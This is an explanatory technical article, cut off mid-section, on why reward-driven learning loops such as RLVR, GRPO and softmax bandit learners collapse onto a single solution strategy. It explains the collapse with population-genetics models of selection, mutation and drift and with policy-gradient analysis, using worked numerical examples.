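# Why Evaluator-Driven Self-Improvement Loops Collapse onto a Single Strategy

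## Selection, mutation and drift in a loop that scores its own attempts

An evaluator-driven loop repeatedly generates attempts at a task, scores them automatically, and makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely in the next round. Many AI systems improve this way. Such loops often end with nearly every attempt using the same method, even when several methods work equally well. Population genetics has studied a similar pattern for about a century, in which one variant of a gene often replaces all the others in a population, sometimes because it is advantageous and sometimes by chance. The mathematics developed there applies to evaluator-driven loops with few changes.

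### The loop, its strategies and how to count them

A news site that tests its headlines runs an everyday version of the loop. Software writes a dozen headlines for an article, shows each to some visitors, counts the clicks, and then shows the most-clicked headlines to more of the later visitors. It bases the next article's headlines on the ones that worked. At first, some headlines are questions, some open with a number, and some quote a person in the story. After a few months, nearly all of them are questions. Nobody at the site chose that, and the quotations may have drawn almost as many clicks.

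In AI, the attempts are usually solutions, programs or plans, and the evaluator is often a program that checks them. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts self-improving systems by whether the loop changes the model's parameters or the scaffold around the model, meaning its prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a central method for training language models to reason, changes the parameters. The model writes several solutions to a mathematics problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the model more likely to produce the solutions that passed.

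A strategy is a group of attempts that solve the task in the same way, such as by the same proof method or the same kind of code edit. Deciding whether two attempts share a strategy takes judgement. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, grouped valid solutions by core method, regardless of wording, and had people audit the grouping. Finer criteria would have produced more strategies from the same data, so strategy counts are comparable only when the same criteria are used.

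Collapse is the state in which one strategy holds nearly all the probability or nearly all the population. To measure how close a loop has come to it, Yu and colleagues use the effective number of strategies, the exponential of the entropy:

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of strategy i. Four strategies at 25% each give an effective number of 4. If one of them rises to 97% and the others fall to 1% each, all four still exist, but the effective number is 1.18. This suits language models, which almost never give any answer a probability of exactly zero. A strategy can be gone for every practical purpose while remaining possible on paper.

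### Finding the best strategy and losing the others

Training is partly meant to concentrate a model's attempts. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 10% of its attempts, by an equally valid method B in another 10%, and makes various mistakes in the remaining 80%. Training might take it to 50% A and 50% B, or to 98% A and 2% B. Both outcomes get a perfect score from the evaluator, and both have lower entropy over all attempts than before training. But the effective number of correct strategies is still 2 in the first outcome and drops to 1.10 in the second.

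Yu and colleagues make the distinction exact by splitting the entropy of complete attempts, H(Y), according to whether the attempt passed:

H(Y) = H(R) + p₊ H(Y | passed) + p₋ H(Y | failed)

Here p₊ and p₋ are the chances of passing and failing, and H(R) is the uncertainty about which will happen. The last term falls as the model makes fewer mistakes, which is ordinary learning. The middle term can fall because the model loses valid methods, but also because it keeps them all and comes to phrase a method in only one way. Only a narrowing of the distribution over valid methods counts as losing strategies.

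Two test scores show the difference in practice. Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each try, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the benchmark score is the average over problems. Since p is unknown, researchers usually estimate pass@k for each problem by drawing n ≥ k answers, counting the c correct ones, and computing 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

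Suppose method A solves 60 problems out of 100, and method B solves 50, including 20 that A fails on. If a model always uses A, its pass@1 and pass@64 are both 60%, because repeating A does not solve the problems it fails on. A model that picks A or B by coin toss has a lower pass@1, 55%, but a pass@64 of almost exactly 80%. A loop that rewards single answers will tend to select the model that always uses A.

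Real training runs show hints of this. Yu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter language model under six RLVR algorithms. The trained model with the highest single-answer accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark, 77.2%, solved 92.6% of the problems within 64 tries, while two others solved 94.0% and 94.8%. They ran each algorithm only once, so gaps of a point or two are weak evidence. It is more telling that every trained model for which they could report the figure had lost some of its range of correct methods.

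A strategy that does worse today may also be the one the task requires tomorrow. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, consider copies of an agent that each choose between two actions. The environment rewards one action in 80% of generations and the other in 20%, and only the copies that took the rewarded action reproduce. The 80% action is always the better choice for a single copy, but a population in which every copy takes it dies out the first time the reward switches. Its chance of lasting ten generations is about 11%. The population that grows fastest in the long run divides its copies 80 to 20 between the two actions, although its average copy earns a reward only 68% of the time. The exact split depends on the strong assumptions that reproduction is all-or-nothing and that the reward switches for every copy at once, and Brennan and colleagues note that relaxing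 them can change it. The danger of holding one strategy in a changing environment depends much less on these assumptions.

### Selection

Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, start from exponential growth. Let the number of individuals using strategy i grow at a rate fᵢ, the strategy's fitness. Its share pᵢ is that number divided by the size of the whole population, and differentiating the fraction gives

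dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

where f̄ = Σ pⱼ fⱼ is the average fitness. Biologists and game theorists know this as the replicator equation. A strategy gains share when it beats the average, so a strategy whose own score never changes will start to shrink once better ones have pulled the average above it.

The replicator equation can describe learning as well as biological evolution. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) treats the population share as the probability that a learner chooses an action, and the fitness as the action's value. The paper cites theorems showing that certain learning rules approach the replicator equation as their steps become very small.

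If two strategies have average scores of 0.6 and 0.5, and the better one starts with a 1% share, the overall average is 0.501. The better strategy's share then grows by 0.01 × 0.099, or about 0.001 per unit of time. At a share of 50% it grows by 0.025 per unit, about twenty-five times as fast, and growth slows again as the share nears 100%. The logarithm of the ratio of the two shares rises at a constant rate equal to the gap in scores, 0.1. Going from 1% to 99% raises this logarithm by 2 ln 99, or 9.19, which takes about 92 units of time. The share takes about 24 units to go from 1% to 10%, another 44 to reach 90%, and another 24 to reach 99%. Halving the gap in scores doubles all of these times but doesn't change the final outcome.

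The number of training rounds in 92 units depends on how the loop turns scores into copies. Taylor and Jonker also give a version for separate generations, which multiplies each share by (1 + fᵢ)/(1 + f̄). In that version, the same change takes about 142 generations. A loop that copies attempts in strict proportion to their scores takes about 50 generations.

Hofbauer (1985), in *The Selection Mutation Equation*, recalls Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, the classical result that average fitness keeps rising under selection alone. With fixed scores, the rate of increase equals the variance of the scores in the population. In the example, the variance is 0.0025 when the strategies have equal shares and about 0.0001 when the better one holds 99%, so improvement slows toward zero as the population loses variety.

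If the two scores are equal, both sides of the equation are zero and the shares don't change. Selection with fixed scores therefore explains why worse strategies disappear, but not why equally good ones do.

### Mutation

Mutation is any process that moves probability to other strategies regardless of score. In learning systems it is usually called exploration. It can take the form of occasional random choices, random edits to a program, or a higher sampling temperature, which raises the probability of a model's less likely words.

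Hofbauer discusses a form of the equation in which selection and mutation enter as separate terms. For one inferior strategy with share q and disadvantage s, which receives new members from the better strategy at a rate u, it reads

dq/dt = −s q (1 − q) + u (1 − q)

Selection removes members of the inferior strategy and mutation replaces them, and the two balance when the strategy's share, q, equals u/s. With u = 0.001 and s = 0.1, the inferior strategy persists at a share of 1%. Letting mutation run in both directions at the same rate lowers that share only slightly, to 0.99%. If mutation runs only toward the inferior strategy and u exceeds s, the inferior strategy takes over.

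In this selection-mutation balance, the inferior strategy lowers the average score by s times its share. That share is u/s, so the average score falls by u however bad the strategy is. Keeping a strategy with s = 0.1 at a share of 10% instead of 1% takes a mutation rate of 0.01, which lowers the average score by 0.01. But u is only the rate of mutation into that particular strategy. If exploration spreads a mutation rate of 0.001 evenly over a hundred alternatives, each gets 0.00001. The same strategy then survives at a share of 0.01%, so in most loops it hardly ever appears.

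Mutation can maintain two strategies much more easily when they are equally good (s = 0). If the mutation rate is the same in both directions, mutation moves their shares towards one half each. In an infinite population, any rate above zero is enough, given time.

Hofbauer also found that the shares in that genetic model always settle down when the mutation rate depends only on the resulting strategy, as with a learner that occasionally picks an option at random. When the rate also depends on the starting strategy, the shares can cycle forever, as in a three-variant case Hofbauer constructs. The guarantee of settling therefore does not cover a loop that edits existing programs, because what an edit can produce depends on the program it started from.

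Exploration need not run at a constant rate. Garrido-Merchán writes the limiting equation for a learner that favours higher-valued actions but keeps some randomness at a fixed temperature as a replicator term plus an entropy term. The entropy term acts as mutation by pushing the shares towards equality.

### Drift

The equations so far treat shares as smooth quantities, but actual loops draw a limited number of attempts. Yu and colleagues used eight per problem in each training round. A strategy with a share of 1% is missing from 92% of such groups, and its score cannot raise its share when it is missing. Drift is the random change in shares that comes from sampling a finite number of attempts.

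Patrick Moran's 1958 paper *Random Processes in Genetics* proposed a model of a population that always has N members. Suppose i of them use a new strategy with relative fitness r, so that r = 1.1 means a 10% advantage. At each step, the process picks one member to copy, giving those with the new strategy r times the usual chance, and picks one member at random to remove. The count i rises when the copied member uses the new strategy and the removed member uses the old one, and falls in the opposite case. Both changes require picking one member of each kind, so a rise is r times as likely as a fall, whatever the current count.

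This makes the process a gambler's ruin, a series of bets at odds of r to 1 that ends when the count reaches 0 or N. The fixation probability, the chance that a strategy starting from a small share ends up as the only one left, is for a single copy

(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N)

With N = 100 and a 10% advantage, a single copy of the better strategy has about a 9% chance of reaching fixation. Otherwise it dies out, nearly always while it is still rare. With a 1% advantage the chance is 1.6%, hardly better than the 1% chance of a newcomer with no advantage. In a loop that copies in proportion to score, the strategy that scored 0.6 against 0.5 has r = 1.2. Starting from one member in a hundred, it was certain to win under the replicator equation, but here it wins one time in six. Starting with ten copies would raise that to 84%.

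Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, derived a general formula for the same question by treating the share as a continuously diffusing quantity. For organisms with two copies of each gene, a neutral mutant fixes with probability 1/(2N) and an advantageous one with probability of about 2s, where s is its advantage. With a 10% advantage, the fuller formula gives about 18%, twice the figure from the Moran process. The figures differ because the Moran process replaces members one at a time, which produces twice as much drift as replacing the whole generation at once, as in the older model by Sewall Wright that Moran modified. A loop that discards its entire batch after each round is closer to Wright's model, and it still loses about four out of five new variants with a 10% advantage.

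Kimura also let the advantage vary randomly between generations. A gene that is better on average can then be lost even from a population so large that sampling hardly matters. If the mean advantage is a tenth of its variance and the gene starts at a frequency of 1%, its chance of fixing is about 3%. Something similar should happen in a loop whose evaluator draws different test problems each round, since a run of problems that suit the old strategy hurts every copy of the new one at once.

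Drift can also eliminate strategies that are as good as the ones that survive. If nothing reintroduces lost strategies, one eventually takes over the population, and when all are equally good, each one's chance of doing so equals its starting share. In the Moran process, when two equally good strategies start with 50 members each, it takes an average of about 6,900 birth-death steps for one to disappear, or 69 replacements per member. The number of replacements per member grows in proportion to population size.

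Mutation can hold this off, but a very low rate is no longer enough. Moran solved the case with mutation in both directions, where the outcome depends on the product Nu, the expected number of mutants per generation. When Nu is well above one, the population usually contains a mixture of the two strategies. When it is well below one, the population spends most of its time close to a single strategy and occasionally switches to the other. For N = 100 and u = 0.001, Nu is 0.1, and one or the other of two equally good strategies holds more than 90% of the population roughly four-fifths of the time.

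### When the score depends on the shares

Taylor and Jonker let a strategy's fitness depend on the state of the whole population. A reward is frequency-dependent when it changes with how common the strategy is. This dependence is negative when rarity raises the reward and positive when rarity lowers it.

The textbook example of negative dependence is the hawk-dove game, which Garrido-Merchán works through. Two animals contest a resource worth 2 points. Hawks fight each other, and the loser of a fight loses 4 points. A dove yields to a hawk and shares with another dove. If a fraction p of the population are hawks, a hawk earns 2 − 3p on average and a dove earns 1 − p. When 10% are hawks, hawks earn 1.7 and doves 0.9, so hawks spread. When 90% are hawks, hawks earn −0.7 and doves 0.1, so hawks decline. The population settles at half hawks and half doves, where everybody earns 0.5 on average.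 In a population of only doves, each would earn 1, so the advantage of being rare can sustain a mixture that earns less than a single strategy would.

A designer can deliberately add negative frequency dependence. If each strategy in the running example gets a bonus of 0.2 times the share of attempts that do not use it, the strategies that score 0.6 and 0.5 settle at 75% and 25% of attempts. The average score, excluding the bonus, falls from 0.6 to 0.575. With a bonus factor of 0.1 or less, the weaker strategy would still disappear, because even at its rarest the bonus could not make up the gap in scores. Between strategies with equal scores, any bonus factor above zero leads to an even split without lowering the average score. The bonus has to go only to attempts that pass the evaluator, or the loop will start rewarding failed attempts for being unusual.

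Positive dependence works in the other direction. Suppose each strategy's fitness equals its share, and two strategies start at 55% and 45%. The leader has a fitness of 0.55 against an average of 0.505, so its share grows, which raises its fitness further. It reaches 99% after about 8 units of time, or about 11 if it starts at 51%. An exact tie would in theory last forever, but even a tiny disturbance would break it.

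In AI, positive dependence can arise even when nobody put it in the reward. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), for example, traces it to two ordinary features of training.

The checker gives every correct answer the same reward, so nothing favours keeping a second method, and the model learns from its own current output. The same paper argues that a method with a small early lead turns up more often, receives more reinforcement, and so turns up more often still. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses this as a formula in which the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes at the rate pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ, where p is an outcome's probability and a is its advantage (its reward relative to a baseline). When the advantages are equal, the more probable outcome's lead grows, as it would if fitness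 were proportional to share. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches the same equation for the competition among correct answers and identifies it with a coordination game, in which players gain by doing what the others do.

Mutation has a harder job here than it has between strategies with fixed, equal scores. When fitness equals share and mutation runs both ways at rate u, the leader's share p follows

dp/dt = (2p − 1)(p(1 − p) − u)

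Since p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4, an even split is stable only if u exceeds 1/4. At u = 0.01, the leader still ends with a 99% share. Weaker positive dependence lowers the threshold in proportion, but never to zero. Exploration below the threshold only reduces the winner's share. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) cites related results in which exploration changes how many resting points a learning system has and which are stable.

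With three or more strategies, frequency dependence can also produce cycles without a winner, as in rock-paper-scissors.

### Three routes to collapse

A loop can lose its variety because one strategy scores higher, because strategies gain an advantage from being common, or because chance eliminates some strategies that score equally well. The final state looks much the same in each case, but repeating the run from the same starting point helps to tell the causes apart.

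If one strategy scores higher and the population is large, that strategy wins every time, even from a small initial share. If strategies gain an advantage from being common, the one that starts with the largest share usually wins, and changing the initial shares changes the winner. If chance decides the winner (drift), the result varies from run to run, with each strategy winning in proportion to its initial share, and a larger population slows the process. More attempts per round therefore help against drift. They do little against a difference in scores, and when being common is an advantage, they only make the early leader's win more predictable.

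The routes also combine. If a model uses two equally good methods with equal probability, eight attempts will split four to four only 27% of the time. The other 73% of the time, one method is ahead after the first round by chance alone, and that lead grows if common methods receive more reinforcement.

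## A bandit learner that trains on its own choices

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of options, called arms after the levers of slot machines. In each round it picks one arm and sees only that arm's reward. The headline test described earlier is a bandit problem if each kind of headline counts as an arm. Only what the learner has learned carries over between rounds, so if it ends up using a single arm, the cause must be the rewards, the learning rule or chance.

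A common kind of learner keeps a number θᵢ for each arm and picks arm i with probability

pᵢ = exp(θᵢ) / Σ exp(θⱼ)

This is the softmax policy, the same formula language models use to turn scores for possible next words into probabilities. After each round, policy-gradient training shifts the numbers θᵢ in the direction that raises the expected reward.

Suppose a bandit has three arms, where A and B always give a reward of 1 and C always gives 0. The learner starts by picking A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, so its average reward is 0.8. It only has to stop picking C to reach a perfect score. How often it ends up picking B depends on which gradient it follows.

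### From the policy gradient to the replicator equation

The average reward is r̄ = Σ pⱼrⱼ. Its derivative with respect to θᵢ is pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), and ordinary gradient ascent changes each θᵢ at that rate. The factor pᵢ appears because the parameter of a rarely chosen arm has little effect on the average.

The natural gradient removes that factor. It measures a step by how far the probabilities move instead of how far the parameters move, which means multiplying the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the so-called Fisher information matrix. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, show that for a softmax policy the ordinary gradient is this same matrix times the list of rewards. The two cancel and leave

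dθᵢ/dt = rᵢ

apart from a constant added to every θᵢ, which has no effect on the probabilities. An arm's share changes at the rate pᵢ(dθᵢ/dt − Σ pⱼ dθⱼ/dt), so the result is

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

This is the replicator equation, with reward as fitness. For steps of finite size η, the corresponding rule multiplies each share by exp(ηrᵢ), then rescales the shares to sum to one (*Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, 2025). With η = 1, this is a standard form of the replicator equation for separate generations (*Neural Replicator Dynamics*, 2019).

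Economists arrived at the same equation from a simple model of habit. In John Cross's 1973 rule, rewards lie between 0 and 1. A learner that picks arm i and receives r moves pᵢ a fraction r of the remaining way to 1 and shrinks every other share by the same fraction. The average change in pᵢ is then pᵢrᵢ(1 − pᵢ) − pᵢ Σ pⱼrⱼ, where the sum is over the other arms, which simplifies to pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄). Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin proved in 1997 that as the steps become smaller and more frequent, the learner's path over any fixed stretch of time approaches that of the replicator equation. Their theorem does not cover the infinite long run, where chance can take the learner away from that path.

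### Two equally good arms

Under the natural gradient, θ_A and θ_B rise at the same speed, so A and B keep their 5:3 ratio. C's share falls below 1% after about 3.2 units of time, and the learner ends at 62.5% A and 37.5% B. The effective number of strategies among correct choices stays at 1.94.

The ordinary gradient brings back the factor pᵢ, which favours A because the learner picks it more often. Subtracting the speed of θ_B from that of θ_A gives

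d/dt ln(p_A/p_B) = (p_A − p_B)(1 − r̄)

At the start this rate is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04 per unit of time. Both factors are positive as long as A leads and C has any share, so the ratio keeps rising. Without C, r̄ would be 1 and the shares would not change. The learner reinforces success only relative to the average, so the shares of two equally successful arms diverge only if some choices fail.

Barzdukas and colleagues use the variables vᵢ = exp(−θᵢ) to prove that the lead keeps growing. Between equally good arms, the difference v_B − v_A stays constant while both variables shrink, and p_A/p_B equals v_B/v_A. They leave open whether B's share eventually vanishes or levels off at some positive value. It vanishes because the gradient's components sum to zero, which keeps the sum of all the θᵢ constant, and therefore the product of the vᵢ as well. C's variable grows without limit, so v_A × v_B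 must go to zero. Since v_B always exceeds v_A by the same amount, v_A must go to zero, and so must B's share. The same argument works for any number of arms with fixed rewards, provided that at least one arm is worse than the best and one of the best starts ahead of the others.

B declines slowly, however, because C's share shrinks in proportion to 1/t, which slows the process that separates A from B. The ratio of A to B ends up growing roughly as the square root of t.

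| Time | A | B | C | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 65% | 29% | 6% | 2.2 |
| 100 | 81% | 18% | 0.6% | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 92% | 7.5% | 0.06% | 12 |
| 10,000 | 97% | 2.6% | 0.005% | 38 |

By time 100, the average reward is already 0.994. Most of B's decline happens after the reward has stopped visibly improving, so someone watching only the reward would think the run had finished.

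The factor pᵢ also delays the discovery of better strategies. Under the ordinary gradient, the earlier rise from 1% to 99%, with rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, takes about 1,080 units of time instead of 92, nearly all of it spent near 1% or 99%. With three arms, a better strategy can fall further behind a worse one for a while. If arms with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 have shares of 10%, 50% and 40%, the second arm pulls further ahead of the first, because being five times as common outweighs a reward that is 0.1 lower.

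### How a learner stops trying the better arm

So far the learner has known every arm's average reward. A real bandit learner has to sample, and it gets no information about the arms it does not pick.

Under Cross's rule, each reward moves the shares by a small fraction δ. Sampling makes the split between the equally good arms A and B drift until one arm has everything. A wins in 62.5% of runs and B in the other 37.5%. Larger steps make this drift faster. Once C is gone, the expected product of the two shares falls by a fraction δ² per round. In Wright's model, it falls by the same fraction per generation in a population of 1/δ² members, so a learner with δ = 0.1 drifts like a population of 100.

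When the arms are unequal, unlucky samples can make a learner settle permanently on the worse one. Suppose a greedy learner tries each arm once and then always picks the one with the higher average. One arm always pays 0.5. The other pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise pays nothing, so its expected payoff is higher, at 0.6. If its first try fails, its average is 0, and the learner never returns to it. A bad run later can have the same effect. Altogether, the greedy learner ends up on the worse arm in two-thirds of runs, and trying each arm ten times at the start only reduces that to 41%.

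The problem can occur even when the learner experiments optimally. Michael Rothschild showed in 1974 that a shop testing two prices this way can settle forever on the less profitable one, because beyond some point another experiment costs more than the shop expects to gain from it. Economists call this incomplete learning, and it can lead identical shops with identical customers to settle on different prices.

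*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, a 2025 paper by Aleksandrs Slivkins, Yunzong Xu and Shiliang Zuo, identifies when greedy choice succeeds for a learner that knows something in advance about how the arms' rewards are related. Roughly, learning a bad arm's true average must be enough to reveal that the arm is not the best. For example, a learner that knows the best arm averages 0.6 will not settle on one that averages 0.5, but a learner without such knowledge cannot tell from that 0.5 whether a better arm exists.

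Policy-gradient learners choose arms at random, so they never rule one out completely, but some come close. A sampled natural gradient credits the chosen arm with its reward divided by the probability of choosing it. Suppose the two arms give rewards of 1 and 0.8, the learner starts at even odds, and the step size is 0.5. Picking the worse arm once raises its probability from 50% to 69%, and picking it again raises it to 80%. The chance of trying the better arm shrinks so quickly that in about 18% of runs the learner never tries it.

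One problem is that any positive reward makes the learner more likely to repeat the choice. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, a reference level that the reward has to beat. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung and colleagues (2020) compared baselines an equal distance above and below the one that minimises noise in the gradient estimate. Both gave equally noisy estimates, but the low baseline made the learner commit to whatever it had just tried, while the high one made it move away from its recent choices and try others. For the natural gradient, they proved that even the minimum-noise baseline can lead the learner to settle on a worse arm, and that some larger baselines guarantee it reaches the best one.

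Mei, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, showed that the sampled natural gradient also reaches the best arm if the baseline is the policy's own average reward. In the example, that average is 0.9 when both arms are equally likely, so a reward of 0.8 counts as −0.1 and lowers the probability of choosing the worse arm. However, the learner has to know the average, which it could normally only estimate.

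### What the convergence proofs promise

The ordinary gradient is less prone to locking onto one arm, because of the same factor that slowed it down earlier. As an arm's probability approaches 1, each further success moves its parameter less. Even if the learner picked one arm forever, the probability of the others would shrink no faster than 1/t. The sum of 1/t over all rounds is infinite, so the learner is certain to try something else again. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2025) used this in *Small steps no more* to prove that the sampled ordinary gradient converges to the best arm with probability one at any constant learning rate, provided no two arms have the same average reward. An earlier paper from the same group, *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024), had required very small learning rates.

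Even when convergence is guaranteed, it can take impractically long. In a simulation with four arms, Mei, Dai and colleagues ran the learner ten times at each learning rate, for a million rounds per run. All the runs at rates of 1 and 10 found the best arm, but one run at a rate of 100 and three at a rate of 1,000 were still stuck near a worse one.

In *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*, Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025) studied how the learning rate affects regret with two arms. Regret is the reward lost compared with always picking the best arm. If the learning rate is slightly below the gap between the two average rewards, regret grows only with the logarithm of time. Above the gap, regret can grow as a power of time, because too many runs fail. They tested this on arms that give rewards of +1 or −1, with average rewards of 0.1 and 0, running the learner 10,000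 times for 20,000 rounds at each learning rate. With a learning rate of half the gap, 0.06% of runs did worse than always choosing at random. This rose to 0.5% at the gap itself, 3.6% at twice the gap and 15.5% at five times the gap. Most runs clearly succeeded or clearly failed, so an average over runs describes neither group well.

The problem is worse when there are many bad arms. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, studied two nearly equal good arms among many very poor ones. As the poor arms lose probability, the two good ones gain it, and whichever is ahead gains more. Small random differences therefore grow exponentially during this phase, and the learner in effect picks a winner at random. In Lattimore's approximation, the effects of noise and of the better arm's real advantage Δ grow at the same rate, so the chance that the worse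 arm comes out ahead depends on the ratio 2Δ/√η, where η is the learning rate. With Δ = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.01, that chance is about 42%. Reducing the learning rate to 0.0001 lowers it to about 2% but makes learning a hundred times slower.

In *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*, Jia and Ouyang (2026) prove logarithmic regret for the same continuous-time model whenever the learning rate is below 2Δ/(ds), minimised over the worse arms, where d is the number of arms and s is the larger of the two reward variances being compared. This does not conflict with Lattimore's result, because their bound also contains a constant that grows exponentially with the number of arms. With ten arms, a smallest gap of 0.1, a largest gap of 1, unit variances and a learning rate at half the threshold, that constant exceeds 10¹⁴. A learner that loses at most 1 per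 round could therefore learn nothing for the first hundred trillion rounds and still satisfy the bound.

None of these guarantees ensures variety. Most assume a single best arm. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) allows ties and bounds the regret, which is the reward lost by choosing arms outside the tied group. A learner that divides its choices evenly among the best arms therefore has the same regret as one that always chooses the same best arm.

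### Exploration as mutation

The simplest form of exploration mixes in uniform random choice. With K arms and a mixing rate ε, this adds the term ε(1/K − pᵢ) to the equation for each arm's share pᵢ. The term is mutation at a constant rate, and it keeps the learner testing every arm.

Any positive mixing rate also brings A and B to equal shares in the example when combined with the natural gradient. With the ordinary gradient, a small mixing rate isn't enough, because mixing ensures that C is still chosen, and C's failures keep widening the gap between A and B. At a learning rate of 1, an even split is stable only if ε is above about 0.066. At that threshold, C gets a ninth of all choices and the average reward falls to 0.89.

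An entropy bonus does the same job much more cheaply. The learner maximises its average reward plus e times the entropy of its policy:

Σ pᵢRᵢ − e Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here Rᵢ is arm i's average reward and e is the strength of the bonus. The derivative with respect to pᵢ is Rᵢ − e ln pᵢ − e, the form that *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games* (2022) gives for learners in a game. At the optimum no transfer of probability between arms can help, so this derivative is the same for every arm. Solving for pᵢ gives

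pᵢ ∝ exp(Rᵢ/e)

Equally good arms therefore get equal shares at any positive bonus strength, regardless of which gradient the learner follows or where it started. With e = 0.1, A and B each settle at almost exactly 50% and C at 0.002%. The bonus succeeds where weak uniform mixing fails because its push on an arm, −e ln pᵢ, grows without limit as the arm becomes rare. It also acts directly on the policy, so it can raise the share of an arm the learner has stopped trying.

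The bonus does much less to preserve strategies that are slightly worse. The odds in favor of the better of two arms are exp(gap/e), so a reward gap of 0.1 gives odds of 2.7 to 1 at strength 0.1, but 22,000 to 1 at strength 0.01. A designer can't simply choose a high strength, because the bonus also raises the probability of wrong answers. Suppose a question has two correct answers worth 1 and a million wrong ones worth 0. At strength 0.1, the wrong answers take 96% of the probability. At 0.05 they take only 0.1%, but the odds against a strategy that scores 0.1 less than the best are already 7.4 to 1. Language models have vast numbers of possible wrong answers, which lowers the usable strength.

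A KL penalty replaces the uniform pull with a pull towards a reference policy, usually the model as it was before training. The learner maximises Σ pᵢRᵢ − b Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), where qᵢ is the reference probability and b the strength of the penalty. The same calculation gives

pᵢ ∝ qᵢ exp(Rᵢ/b)

The million wrong answers do less harm here if the reference already gives them low probability. With the starting shares as the reference, A and B return to 5:3 at any positive penalty strength. But the penalty preserves the reference's ratios, so a correct method that started out a hundred times rarer than another stays a hundred times rarer.

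The formula also describes training without a penalty under the natural gradient, where each share at time t is proportional to its starting value times exp(Rᵢt). Stopping at time t therefore gives the same policy as training to convergence with a KL penalty of strength 1/t towards the starting policy. For example, a penalty of 0.01 keeps as much variety as stopping after 100 units of time.

### Language models as bandit players

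A language model can play a bandit without training by reading a record of its earlier choices and rewards, then naming its next choice. In the 2025 paper *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Thomas Schmied and colleagues tested this with Google's Gemma 2 models, which are small by current standards. The models tended to settle early on the best of the few arms they had tried and leave many others untested. The smallest also tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in the record, even when its rewards were low, which is positive frequency dependence inside the prompt. The models could often explain what a good exploration method would choose, but then picked the greedy option. Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning made them explore more and get higher rewards, but their exploration was still suboptimal.

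Another paper from 2025, *When Greedy Wins* by Sanxing Chen and colleagues, found that such training can also make a model greedier. They trained language models on bandits both by reinforcement learning and by imitating an expert algorithm, upper confidence bound, which adds a bonus to arms it has seldom tried. The trained models matched standard bandit algorithms on average reward and still did well in games six times longer than those in training. Yet they were more likely than the untrained models to abandon the best arm early and never return. These failures didn't show up in the average reward, as was also the case for the simple learners that Baudry and colleagues tested.

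The arms can also be whole ways of behaving within one model. Barzdukas and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to answer as one of two characters, with about equal probability. "Alice" answered multiple-choice questions correctly when they were labelled A and refused the same questions when they were labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to the questions labelled A, using GRPO, a common algorithm that the next section examines. The model came to answer as Alice nearly every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labelled B. A 27-billion-parameter model went from 46% to 92% on label A and from 44% to zero on label B. The reward clearly favoured Alice, so this collapse came from selection and did not depend on chance.

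Another experiment in the paper is closer to the case of A, B and C. The model began as a mixture of three policies, weighted 80%, 15% and 5%. They could answer questions labelled up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively, and refused later ones. On questions labelled 2025, the second and third policies are equally good and the first fails. After training on those questions, the model answered them well but still did poorly on questions labelled 2026, which only the rarest policy could answer. The natural gradient would have kept the two successful policies at 3 to 1, and the ordinary gradient would have widened the gap, so either could explain the result. Further training on questions labelled 2026 improved the model's accuracy on them, which suggests that the rarest policy had survived at a low probability.

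## How one correct method crowds out the others in reasoning models

A ten-sided polygon has 35 diagonals, and a language model can find that number in several ways. The pairs method counts all 45 pairs of corners and subtracts the 10 sides. The corner method multiplies 10 corners by the 7 diagonals at each one and halves the result, since the product counts every diagonal twice. The build-up method starts from a triangle and adds one corner at a time, adding up the new diagonals. A common mistake is to forget the halving and answer 70.

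Suppose a model uses the pairs method in 40% of its attempts, the corner method in 20% and the build-up method in 10%, and makes the mistake in the remaining 30%. Reinforcement learning will move probability between these four options, which are like the arms of a bandit. The checker compares only the final answer with 35, so all three correct methods earn the same reward.

### One GRPO step

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts, say eight. Suppose four use the pairs method, one uses the corner method, none uses the build-up method and three make the mistake. The checker gives a reward of 1 to the five attempts that answered 35 and 0 to the other three.

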